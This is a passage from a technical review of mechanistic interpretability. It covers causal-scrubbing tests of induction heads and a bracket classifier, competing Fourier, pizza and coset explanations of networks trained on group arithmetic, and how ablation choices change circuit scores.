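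Running the two induction heads on unrelated texts raised the loss by a third, from 0.160 to 0.213. The heads therefore matter under resampling as well as under the zero ablation that Olsson and colleagues used on similar models. However, Redwood didn't report the effect of resampling two other second-layer heads, so the increase has no matched random control.

The researchers then split the textbook mechanism into three claims about what the induction heads need:

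- The queries need only the current token's embedding. Replacing everything else that feeds them recovered 51% of the loss.
- The keys need only what the previous-token head copies from the position just before. This recovered 79%.
- The values, which determine what a head copies, need only the embedding of the token at the attended position. This recovered 90%.

With all three restrictions applied together, the score fell to 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The query claim was the weakest by a wide margin, although in the textbook account the query is the simple part and just uses the current token to find a match. Redwood had asked some of the researchers behind the original induction-head work to guess the joint score, and their guesses were roughly right.

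### Four refinements

The researchers next looked for the missing inputs, and added them in stages.

| What may reach the induction heads from the real text | Queries | Keys | Values | Jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook inputs | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Also the current or preceding token, through all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
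| 3. Also everything from four first-layer heads, for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, but with three heads treated as attending to the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first refinement accounts for a side effect of the architecture. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current position, which adds a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream. The induction heads can learn to use this copy along with the original embedding. To test whether this was enough, the researchers took the first-layer attention weights from the unrelated text but let the heads copy the real token at the relevant position. The joint score rose to 62%, so a good deal of the missing information was the same token reaching the induction heads by other routes.

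The second refinement let the induction heads match on more than one token. When "Durs" appears again in "Mrs Dursley", both "D" and "urs" match the earlier occurrence, which is better evidence that "ley" comes next than a match on "urs" alone. Letting queries and keys draw on the current token and the two before it raised the joint score to 76%. A three-token window was the smallest that captured nearly all of the benefit.

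The third refinement dealt with three first-layer heads that often attend to every copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, one of them attended to every "Democratic" in the text. Substituting attention weights from an unrelated text destroys this pattern, because any copies there are in different places. The researchers therefore left these three heads and the previous-token head entirely intact when computing queries and keys. The joint score reached 91%.

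But because this hypothesis leaves four heads intact, the test would still give 91% however those heads used the text. The fourth refinement is more specific. A first-layer head copies token embeddings, so its output is the same whether it attends to the current "Democratic" or an earlier one. The researchers split each of the three heads' outputs into two parts, the output the head would have if it attended only to the current token and a remainder, and took the remainder from the unrelated text. They used these rewritten outputs for the queries and went back to the second refinement's treatment of the keys. The joint score was 86%, five points lower, but the hypothesis now specified what three more heads contribute.

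A further experiment raised this to 89% by describing when the previous-token head behaves unusually. In "I've", for instance, the head attends from "ve" to "I", skipping the apostrophe. The researchers classed positions as typical or atypical using a few rules about quotation marks, articles and full stops, and swapped attention patterns only between positions of the same class. This description was still incomplete, because the head's behaviour also varies among atypical positions.

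### Why 99% and 35% are compatible

Scherlis reported 99% for a previous-token head forced to attend to exactly the previous token. This does not contradict the 35%, because the two figures measure different things.

The earlier experiment changed only where the previous-token head attended, so the other first-layer heads still sent their normal outputs to the induction heads. Its score was also relative to the damage from ablating the previous-token head, so it measured how well "attends to the previous token" describes that one head. A head can fit that description almost perfectly and still supply only part of what the induction heads use. The scrubbing experiment replaced nearly all the other inputs to the induction heads' queries, keys and values, and measured the result against the damage from resampling the induction heads.

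The 79% for keys shows the difference on a smaller scale. In that experiment, the previous-token head could again pass on only the preceding token, but the researchers also replaced the other first-layer heads' contributions to the keys.

### The same wiring under a stricter metric

Average loss can hide errors that cancel. If swaps raise the loss by 0.5 on one token and lower it by 0.5 on another, the average doesn't change and the hypothesis scores 100%, even though the model's behaviour changed on both tokens. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, avoided this by averaging the absolute change in loss at each token. Path patching is related to causal scrubbing but simpler. It tests which paths matter without making claims about the features they carry. The model in their paper had the same design and the same three head numbers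 as Redwood's earlier one, so it was probably the same model.

On this metric, the textbook inputs scored 48.7% for queries, 53.3% for keys, 64.1% for values and 28.2% jointly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested ordinary web text rather than only tokens where induction tends to help, so the fall from 35% to 28.2% isn't due to the metric alone. But both studies found the textbook wiring badly incomplete, and both got higher scores after adding the current token's other routes through the first layer and a three-token window. These additions raised the later study's joint score to 55.2%.

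To find what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at the tokens where the restricted model did worse. Many, such as "Bat" from the surname Batiste, had already appeared in the text. The researchers proposed that head 1.5 has a second behaviour, which they called parroting, where it raises the probability of tokens that have appeared before and tend to recur, whether or not the preceding token matches. Adding the paths needed for parroting increased the joint score to 73.5%.

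The restricted model also did better than the intact one on some tokens. After an earlier mention of the "Newport Folk" festival, the intact model predicted that "Folk" would follow "Newport" again, but the next word was "Jazz". The restricted model made a smaller error because its induction was weakened. Average loss would count this improvement as support for the hypothesis, while the absolute metric counts it as a discrepancy.

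### A bracket-balancing classifier

Redwood also applied causal scrubbing to a transformer with three layers and two heads per layer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and, reading from the right, opening brackets never outnumber closing ones. The researchers thought two heads tested the first condition and a third head tested the second.

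This hypothesis scored 88%. Adding that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket raised the score to 93%. As with induction, the score fell when the hypothesis included more detail about how the important heads get their information. It was 88% with a detailed account of the first test, 84% with a detailed account of the second, and 72% with both.

These percentages aren't comparable with those for induction because the baseline is different. Here 0% means the loss after randomly shuffling the correct labels, which is 4.30. This is very high because the model's predictions are confident and the shuffled labels often contradict them. At 72% recovered, the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and always predicting a 26% chance of balance would have given a lower loss of about 0.57. Redwood's researchers still considered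 the result meaningful, since a few bad swaps greatly increase the loss of a very confident model.

A higher score can also be misleading. In one experiment on the second test, drawing parts of a head's input from separate strings instead of a single one raised the score from 77% to 84%. The researchers concluded that the improvement wasn't legitimate, because the separate draws diluted stray evidence that a string was unbalanced. The first version's 88% was misleading for a different reason. That version left out the check on the first bracket, but strings that pass the simpler count test usually pass the fuller one too, so swaps based on the wrong feature rarely hurt performance.

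### Claims about components and claims about wiring

The experiments supported the claim that these heads in the small language model do induction, although at least one of them probably does something else as well. The results contradicted the claim that only these inputs feed the heads, but they fit fairly well with a weaker claim, that the previous-token head supplies much of what the keys need.

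The claim that only certain inputs matter faces a stricter test than the claim that a head matters. If a head matters, disrupting it should make the model worse, so any clear increase in loss supports the claim. The claim about inputs predicts that replacing all the others will change nothing, so every route the researchers overlooked counts against it. Part of the contrast between the results therefore comes from what each claim predicts. Claims about components can still fail, but they allow for a model sending the same information by several routes.

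Researchers disagree about how much the missing wiring matters. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on *Causal Scrubbing*, later wrote that induction heads were "not the simple circuit which many people claimed", and that such negative results led Redwood to abandon interpretability work a few months later. According to another, more agnostic comment from the team, a score of around 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but nobody had a good account of what the lower scores meant. One early reader worried that the method was too strict about what counts as a circuit.

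The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to check a circuit causally. It also notes that components outside a circuit can handle unusual cases even when the circuit captures the main mechanism. The previous-token head's treatment of apostrophes suggests that details inside a circuit can also handle unusual cases. Causal scrubbing remains hard to satisfy, even in models built to have simple circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes circuits that pass mean-ablation tests but aren't fully faithful under causal scrubbing. In early experiments, satisfying just one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder than passing the mean-ablation tests.

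## 2023–2026: modular addition and its rival explanations

For induction heads, researchers could show which heads matter far more easily than they could identify what supplies their input. Small networks trained on modular addition are easier to explain in full, because the task has a simple mathematical structure and so few possible inputs that researchers can test them all. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reverse-engineered one such network and found that it adds numbers by adding angles. Later researchers agreed that these networks depend on a small set of frequencies, but found more than one way a network can use them.

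### Adding numbers as angles

Addition modulo p means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keeping the remainder after division by p. On a 12-hour clock, 10 plus 3 is 1. The same sum can be done geometrically by turning the clock hand through an angle proportional to each number and reading where it ends up. Full turns drop out because they bring the hand back to where it started.

The numbers can also go round the circle several times. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, so counting from 0 to p takes k full turns. Nanda and colleagues call their algorithm Fourier multiplication. It has four steps:

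1. The embedding turns a into cos wa and sin wa, and b into cos wb and sin wb.
2. The middle of the network combines these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle: cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc.
4. The network does this at a few frequencies and adds up the results. The total is the logit for c.

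Each cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. That step is linear, because cos wc and sin wc are fixed numbers for each c and can be stored in the output weights. Only step 2 has to multiply a function of a by a function of b, and most of the later disagreement is about this step.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. With frequencies 1 and 2, the scores are:

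| Candidate answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequencies 1 and 2 together, the right answer, 2, scores 1.60 higher than the best wrong answers, 1 and 3. With frequency 1 alone, the gap is only 0.38, because 1 and 3 are next to 2 on the circle. At frequency 2 they are further away, so adding it widens the gap.

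The crowding is worse for larger p. With p = 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as high as the right answer. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two frequencies together rule it out.

### A network that adds modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add two numbers modulo p = 113, using inputs of the form "a b =". They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted the training pairs perfectly but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

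The first evidence for the algorithm came from the weights. A Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves of different frequencies, showed that the embeddings used only six of the 56 available frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, made up almost all of the map from MLP neurons to logits. The remainder had less than 0.55% of the map's size.

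If the account is right, the neurons' activations along those ten directions should be waves in a + b. A single wave of the predicted form explained 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance along each. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits across all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c.

The multiplication in step 2 begins in the attention heads. In two of the four heads, the attention weights and the content they multiply both vary with the inputs as waves of the same frequency, so the output contains terms such as cos(wa)cos(wb). The other two heads mainly make the embeddings larger. The MLP neurons multiply further, and 433 of the 512 closely follow a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

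Nanda and colleagues tested these formulas by replacing the activations of all 433 neurons with their quadratic formulas, which raised the loss by only 3%. Keeping only the parts of those formulas that describe the sum, cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b), lowered the loss by 77%. The neurons therefore also carried waves that the algorithm doesn't need, and these slightly hurt the network's predictions.

### Removing frequencies

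Nanda and colleagues then removed frequencies from the logits. Removing any one of the five key frequencies clearly raised the loss, but removing any one of the other 51 did not raise it. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Because they tested every frequency, the other 51 serve as a control.

They repeated the test on four more networks that differed only in the random seed. Each time, they chose the key frequencies from the weights that connect neurons to logits, not from the effects of removal.

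| Seed | Key frequencies | Test loss, intact | Key frequencies removed | All other frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing its key frequencies made every network do worse than chance, with a loss above the 4.73 that comes from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. Every network improved when the other frequencies were removed instead.

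The key frequencies hardly overlapped across the five networks, although all five carry out the same algorithm. No two networks shared more than one key frequency, and the highest Jaccard index for any pair was 1/7, or about 0.14.

When p is prime, nothing in the task favours one frequency over another, so the random starting weights can determine which ones the network uses. Doubling every number modulo p keeps all the sums correct but changes the frequencies of the waves. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2 becomes 3 + 1 = 4, and a wave that had frequency 2 in the old numbering has frequency 1 in the new one. The same works for any multiplier that isn't a multiple of p.

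Nanda and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, the modulus and the number of layers. Every network that generalised after training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) used some version of the algorithm, with two to five key frequencies. In all but one of these networks, the sum of cosines explained more than 80% of the variance in the logits. In the remaining network, it explained 63.9%.

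The removal tests also showed how the algorithm formed. By about epoch 1,400 the main network had memorised its training pairs, and removing the key frequencies made little difference. Between then and epoch 9,400, its performance on the training pairs depended increasingly on those frequencies, while its test loss hardly changed. The test loss fell only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised solution. Dating the circuit by test accuracy alone would therefore place its formation several thousand epochs too late.

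Removing a frequency from the logits is a fairly gentle test, because it edits the network's output after the computation is done. A stricter test removes the frequency from the input weights, so that no later layer can use it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and no attention, trained on addition modulo 31. The researchers ranked the 15 frequencies for this modulus by their strength in the first layer's weights, then kept or removed the strongest ones and compared the results with those for random sets of the same size.

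| Number of frequencies | Keep strongest | Keep random | Remove strongest | Remove random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The figures are test accuracies, averaged over five seeds. Keeping only the strongest frequencies preserved more accuracy than keeping random ones, and removing the strongest reduced accuracy more. Both results held in every seed and for every number of frequencies from 2 to 14. But these networks depended less on a few frequencies than the transformer did. Five of 56 frequencies were enough for the transformer, while these networks lost some accuracy even with the best eight of 15, and still got 83% right without the top two.

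### Why zero and mean ablation agree here

Zero and mean ablation differ only in whether they remove a component's mean, so they are the same operation on a non-constant Fourier component, whose mean over the full table of inputs is zero. As a runs from 0 to p − 1, the angles wa are evenly spaced around the circle, so the values of cos wa add up to zero, as do those of sin wa. The same is true of every non-constant wave in a and b over the full table.

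If the reference set is only a sample of the table, such as the 30% of pairs in the training set, the mean will be slightly off zero, so the two operations will differ slightly.

Resampling instead takes the replacement from another pair of numbers, which has its own sum. In the example of 5 + 4 modulo 7, suppose frequency 2 is taken from the pair 3 + 5, whose sum is 1. Frequency 2 now adds most to the score for the answer 1. That answer scores 0.62 + 1.00 = 1.62, higher than the right answer's 1.00 − 0.22 = 0.78. Zeroing frequency 2 would have left the right answer ahead by 0.38.

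If the other pair is drawn at random, all seven sums are equally likely, and the right answer has the highest logit for only three of them. So accuracy on this example is 43% under resampling and 100% under zero or mean ablation. But the average logit gap between the right answer and any given wrong answer is the same under all three methods, because logit difference is a linear metric.

If all the key frequencies were resampled together from one other pair, the network would confidently give the answer for that pair, so the loss would be much higher than under zero ablation. The same frequencies would still stand out, because the others are too weak to move the logits much whatever value they take.

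This is arithmetic based on the algorithm, not a measured comparison of the three methods. Nanda and colleagues did compare two of them directly on the skip connection that carries the residual stream past the MLP. Zero ablation raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷, and mean ablation raised it to 7.25 × 10⁻⁷. The choice of metric mattered more here than the choice of ablation. Both ablations at least tripled the loss, but it started so low that the network still got every sum right.

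Zero and mean ablation agree for frequencies but can disagree for neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs either zero or a positive number, so its average is positive unless it never fires. In some of their networks, Sager and colleagues found 20 to 50 first-layer neurons that were active on every input and added a constant offset to all the logits. Zero ablation made these neurons look very important, but replacing them with their average activation changed test accuracy by at most 0.003.

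### Clock and pizza

Nanda and colleagues had shown what their network computes and, in some detail, how it multiplies. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a network that can't use attention to multiply. They fixed the attention weights of a one-layer transformer so that attention only added the two embeddings. The network still learned addition modulo 59 perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but it used a different algorithm. They named the original algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza.

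The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. At a given frequency, the midpoint is

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

Its direction depends on half the summed angle, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference between a and b. The factor in front can be negative, which flips the direction, so the network takes absolute values to remove the ambiguity. A ReLU layer can do this easily, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network then uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t to double the half angle. The resulting score for an answer c is approximately

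|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, so the factor is close to zero and the frequency gives almost no information about the answer.

For example, with p = 7 and frequencies 1 and 2, the pairs 1 + 1, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 all have the answer 2. The clock gives the right answer a lead of 1.60 for all three pairs, but the pizza's lead is 1.60 for 1 + 1, 1.10 for 5 + 4 and 0.76 for 6 + 3.

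Zhong and colleagues tested this prediction by keeping only one circle in the embeddings. In the network with fixed attention, overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. In an ordinary transformer, accuracy after the same operation didn't depend on a − b. Breaking accuracy down by a − b revealed which algorithm the network was using, while an average over all pairs would have shown only that one circle isn't enough.

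With one circle kept, the pizza formula also fit the fixed-attention network's logits better than the clock formula, explaining about 99% of the variance compared with about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues also varied how much of the learned attention pattern the network could use, from none to all. As the share rose, networks switched from pizza to clock over a narrow range. Wider networks switched at a larger share, perhaps because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks near the boundary may use the clock at some frequencies and the pizza at others.

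Many networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy, only 34.31% had circular embeddings, and the share was around 10% with two to four layers. This seems hard to reconcile with Nanda and colleagues' finding that all their networks with weight decay used the Fourier algorithm. Part of the difference comes from Zhong and colleagues' test, which counted an embedding as circular only if its four leading components were almost pure waves, so one that mixed two frequencies in a component would fail. But some of the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain these networks.

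### When a good fit can't settle the question

Removing the key frequencies from the logits can't distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, because both need them. Keeping only the waves in a + b can't either, because it replaces the pizza's varying factor with its average, about 0.64, which makes the pizza's output a weaker version of the clock's.

Explained variance is also a poor guide to which formula a network uses. Sager and colleagues generated artificial logits from the clock and pizza formulas and fitted each formula to the other's logits. Each explained 81% of the variance. This figure follows from the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| in the pizza formula, whose average is 2/π and whose average square is 1/2. The best clock fit therefore captures (2/π)² ÷ ½, or about 0.81, of the variance. A researcher who had considered only the clock could fit it to a pizza network and wrongly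 conclude that the account was basically right.

A poor fit can also mislead. In Sager and colleagues' standard networks, the clock formula explained only 57% of the variance in the logits, less than it would in a pure pizza network. Yet the fitted formula alone classified every held-out pair correctly, and two more specific tests ruled out the pizza algorithm. In the first, adding the pizza formula to the fit raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial pizza logits. The second used a statistic from Zhong and colleagues that compares the variation in the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b to its overall variation. Zhong and colleagues report 0.17 for a pizza network and 0.85 for a clock network, while Sager and colleagues' values were all above 0.97.

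These networks have no attention, so a lack of attention doesn't always lead to the pizza algorithm. The difference may lie in how the two numbers enter the network. With fixed attention, the network first adds the two embeddings, and the pizza algorithm's factor follows from that sum. Sager and colleagues' networks have separate weights for a and b, so each neuron can shift the two waves by different amounts. Different neurons are then weak at different values of a − b, and together they can cover every value.

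Nanda and colleagues' main network is a clearer case of the clock algorithm. The clock formula explained 95% of the variance in its logits, well above the 81% expected from a network using only the pizza algorithm.

### Permutations: matrices or cosets

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The 120 rearrangements of five objects form another group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks learn a single algorithm for all finite groups, with Nanda and colleagues' algorithm for modular addition as a special case.

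The proposed algorithm uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for their combination, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is 2 cos w(a+b−c), which is twice the clock's score.

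Chughtai and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer, trained on rearrangements of five objects, and found that two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. Using only that part of the logits lowered the test loss by 70%. Removing the parts their algorithm uses destroyed performance, while removing the rest did no harm and often helped. Which representations a network learned, and in what order, varied between seeds, much like the key frequencies in modular addition. They described this as evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share underlying principles but not particular circuits.

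In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with the same design on the same task but reached a different conclusion. In their account, the network works out which cosets the answer belongs to, without ever multiplying matrices. A subgroup is a smaller group within the group, such as all the rearrangements that leave the fifth object in place. It divides the whole group into equal-sized blocks called cosets. One coset might contain all the rearrangements that put the first object in fifth place.

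In this account, a neuron adds a number that depends on the left rearrangement to a number that depends on the right one. Training tunes the two numbers so that they cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement lies in a particular coset. The neuron fires when the sum is positive, and a second neuron with the signs reversed fires when it is negative. Facts of the form "this object is not in that place" can together identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

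The two accounts share much of their evidence. Stander and colleagues also found that the weights concentrate on a few representations, that the logits correlate with the predicted traces, and that the network needs those weights. But they proved that, for the kinds of subgroup their networks used, counting the cosets that ab and c share produces the same correlation, so a close fit to the traces is expected under either account. They found no sign that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except for one simple representation that records only whether a rearrangement is odd or even.

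Their stronger evidence comes from interventions that the coset account predicts in detail, averaged over 128 networks:

| Change to the network | Accuracy | What the coset account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to the neurons | 100% | The inputs still cancel |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | The inputs no longer cancel |
| Reverse the sign of the right input only | 0% | The inputs no longer cancel |
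| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100%, with lower loss | Each neuron now detects both signs |

The last result is the most informative, because Stander and colleagues saw no reason to expect it if the network were multiplying matrices. Ordinary removal experiments were less informative. Removing the neurons that didn't follow any coset left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks and at 98% or 99% in the other two. This shows that the coset neurons are enough for high accuracy, but a supporter of the matrix account could say that those same neurons multiply matrices.

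The dispute is therefore mostly about what the important parts do rather than which parts are important. It resembles the contrast between claims about induction heads and claims about their inputs, but the rival accounts of modular addition differ in their basic mathematics, not just in which paths they include.

### One algorithm behind the variants?

The coset account doesn't apply directly to addition modulo 113, 59 or 31, because these moduli are prime and their groups have only trivial subgroups, which give no useful cosets. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, extended the account to prime moduli with a looser notion, the approximate coset. They argued that the clock, the pizza and networks without attention all follow one abstract algorithm.

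The idea comes from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. A whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the first limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each list is a coset, and the answer is 10, the only number in both.

With a prime modulus, a network can't divide the numbers into exact cosets of several numbers each. But a neuron whose activation follows a wave of some frequency is active on an approximate coset, a band of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. The numbers lie in a different order around another frequency's circle, so the band for a neuron at that frequency contains different numbers. Wrong answers get support at some frequencies, but only the right answer gets it at all of them.

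McCracken and colleagues also proved how many frequencies this takes. If the network picks m frequencies at random, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 113, four frequencies are enough for a lead of more than a tenth of the maximum score at least half the time. Nanda and colleagues found a similar number, three to five, in their main network and its four reruns, which used the same modulus. The required number grows only with the logarithm of p, as did the number of frequencies that networks learned in McCracken and colleagues' experiments.

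They tested the account by fitting waves to the neurons of clock transformers, pizza transformers and networks without attention, with one to four layers. In the first layer, a single wave for each input fitted most neurons well. Replacing neurons with their fitted waves usually preserved the network's accuracy across many training settings. After they renumbered the inputs to bring every wave to frequency 1, neurons from the three kinds of network looked alike. Later layers of the deeper transformers needed more complicated waves.

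They also tried a modulus that isn't prime, 66, where exact cosets exist. Networks favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66, which produce exact cosets, but also used frequencies that don't. Under the renumbering argument, the choice of frequency can matter when the modulus isn't prime, because renumbering can no longer turn every frequency into every other.

This account is compatible with both the clock and the pizza because it covers little of what distinguishes them. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of links, which programmers can implement in several ways. In this comparison, the clock and the pizza are two implementations of the same algorithm. This is a reasonable way to unify them, but it makes the claim easier to satisfy, because a network qualifies if its neurons follow waves at enough frequencies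 and with suitable shifts, regardless of how it combines the two inputs.

The proposed link to permutations is more tentative because McCracken and colleagues tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' account of the permutation networks. They offer the extension to other groups as a conjecture. Their theory also doesn't explain their finding that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn nearly every available frequency, while adding either an embedding or another layer cuts this to a handful.

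### The stable level of description

The number of neurons that contribute substantially can vary, as can the choice of frequencies. Sager and colleagues changed only how training divides the learning signal among neurons, giving each first-layer neuron a signal of equal size. The number of neurons contributing substantially, estimated from their outgoing weights, rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256. The networks still passed the tests for the same Fourier computation, and test accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

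In wider networks, with 2,048 neurons in the layer, the researchers removed neurons one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least. With standard training, they could keep 95% accuracy with 33 to 98 neurons. With equal signals, they needed 138 to 229, and with a third training method, only 14 to 22. Defining the circuit as the smallest set of neurons that maintains this accuracy would therefore produce very different circuits for the same algorithm.

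Within a single trained network, the most stable finding is that the answer depends on a particular set of frequencies, and zero and mean ablation give almost the same result. The stable description across networks is more abstract. Each network represents the numbers as waves at several frequencies and combines them so that the scores add up at the right answer, but the particular frequencies, the number of neurons and the method of multiplication can vary.

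## 2024: evidence that circuit scores depend on the ablation

In modular addition, zero and mean ablation give the same result for a key frequency because its average contribution is zero. The average output of a language model's head may not be zero. Researchers testing a language-model circuit also have more choices to make, such as whether to remove whole heads or single connections. In 2024, Miller and colleagues catalogued these choices and showed that changing one of them could make a good circuit look bad. Some of these differences arise because zero ablation removes a component's average output while mean ablation keeps it, but others have different causes.

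### Six choices

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation by six choices:

- Granularity. The smallest unit can be a head or MLP block, one of a head's query, key and value inputs, a neuron, or a learned feature.
- Component type. Removing a node changes what every later component receives from it. Removing an edge changes what only one later component receives. Researchers can also remove a branch, which is a complete path from input to output.
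- Replacement value. The options are zeros, a mean, the output on another input, or noise.
- Token positions. The ablation can apply to the whole text or only to certain positions.
- Direction. The experimenter can start from a normal run and remove information, or start from a run on an altered prompt and restore it.
- Set. The intervention can target the circuit or its complement.

The options they list can be combined in 384 ways, though some combinations make no sense, such as restoring information with zeros. Researchers must also choose a metric.

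They then compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. Wang and colleagues replaced heads with their means at particular positions. The study that introduced the search algorithm ACDC replaced edges at every position with their values on an altered prompt, and a study of factual recall restored whole layers. Two circuits from this literature may therefore have different scores only because they were tested differently.

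Two tests of whether a circuit is sufficient can give different results. One runs a normal prompt and ablates every edge outside the circuit. The other runs an altered prompt and restores the circuit's heads to their normal outputs. In the second test, the restored heads send information from the normal prompt to every later component, including along connections outside the circuit, so the circuit's score can include the effects of those connections.

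### A model with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model, so it is hard to tell which of two conflicting scores is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One Tracr model, X-Proportion, computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x.

The model uses only one MLP block and one attention head. The MLP block marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and the head averages the marks up to the current position. The head needs the marks, which arrive along an edge from the MLP block, and each token's position, which arrives along an edge from the input.

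Here is what happens when each edge in turn carries its values from a different text, "z w w y x":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | y | x | z | x | w |
| Normal output | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Output with the other text's marks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Output with the other text's positions | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Resampling the marks ruins the output, but resampling the positions doesn't change it, because the positions are the same in both texts. Zero ablation would erase the positions, so the head could no longer average the right tokens. The edge from the input therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Mean ablation would give the same result as resampling if the experimenter averaged separately at each position, but averaging across positions would erase the positional information.

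This is the clearest case of a constant contribution causing a disagreement, because everything the head uses from that edge is constant.

The difference between zero ablation and resampling had already affected a 2023 comparison, in which Arthur Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic ways of finding circuits. ACDC works backwards from the output, ablating one edge at a time. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which parts of the model it can switch off, and head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate the effect of each ablation. All three used resampling or an approximation to it, but the reference circuit listed the edges needed under zero ablation. The methods therefore scored lower for leaving out edges that had no effect under the ablations they used.

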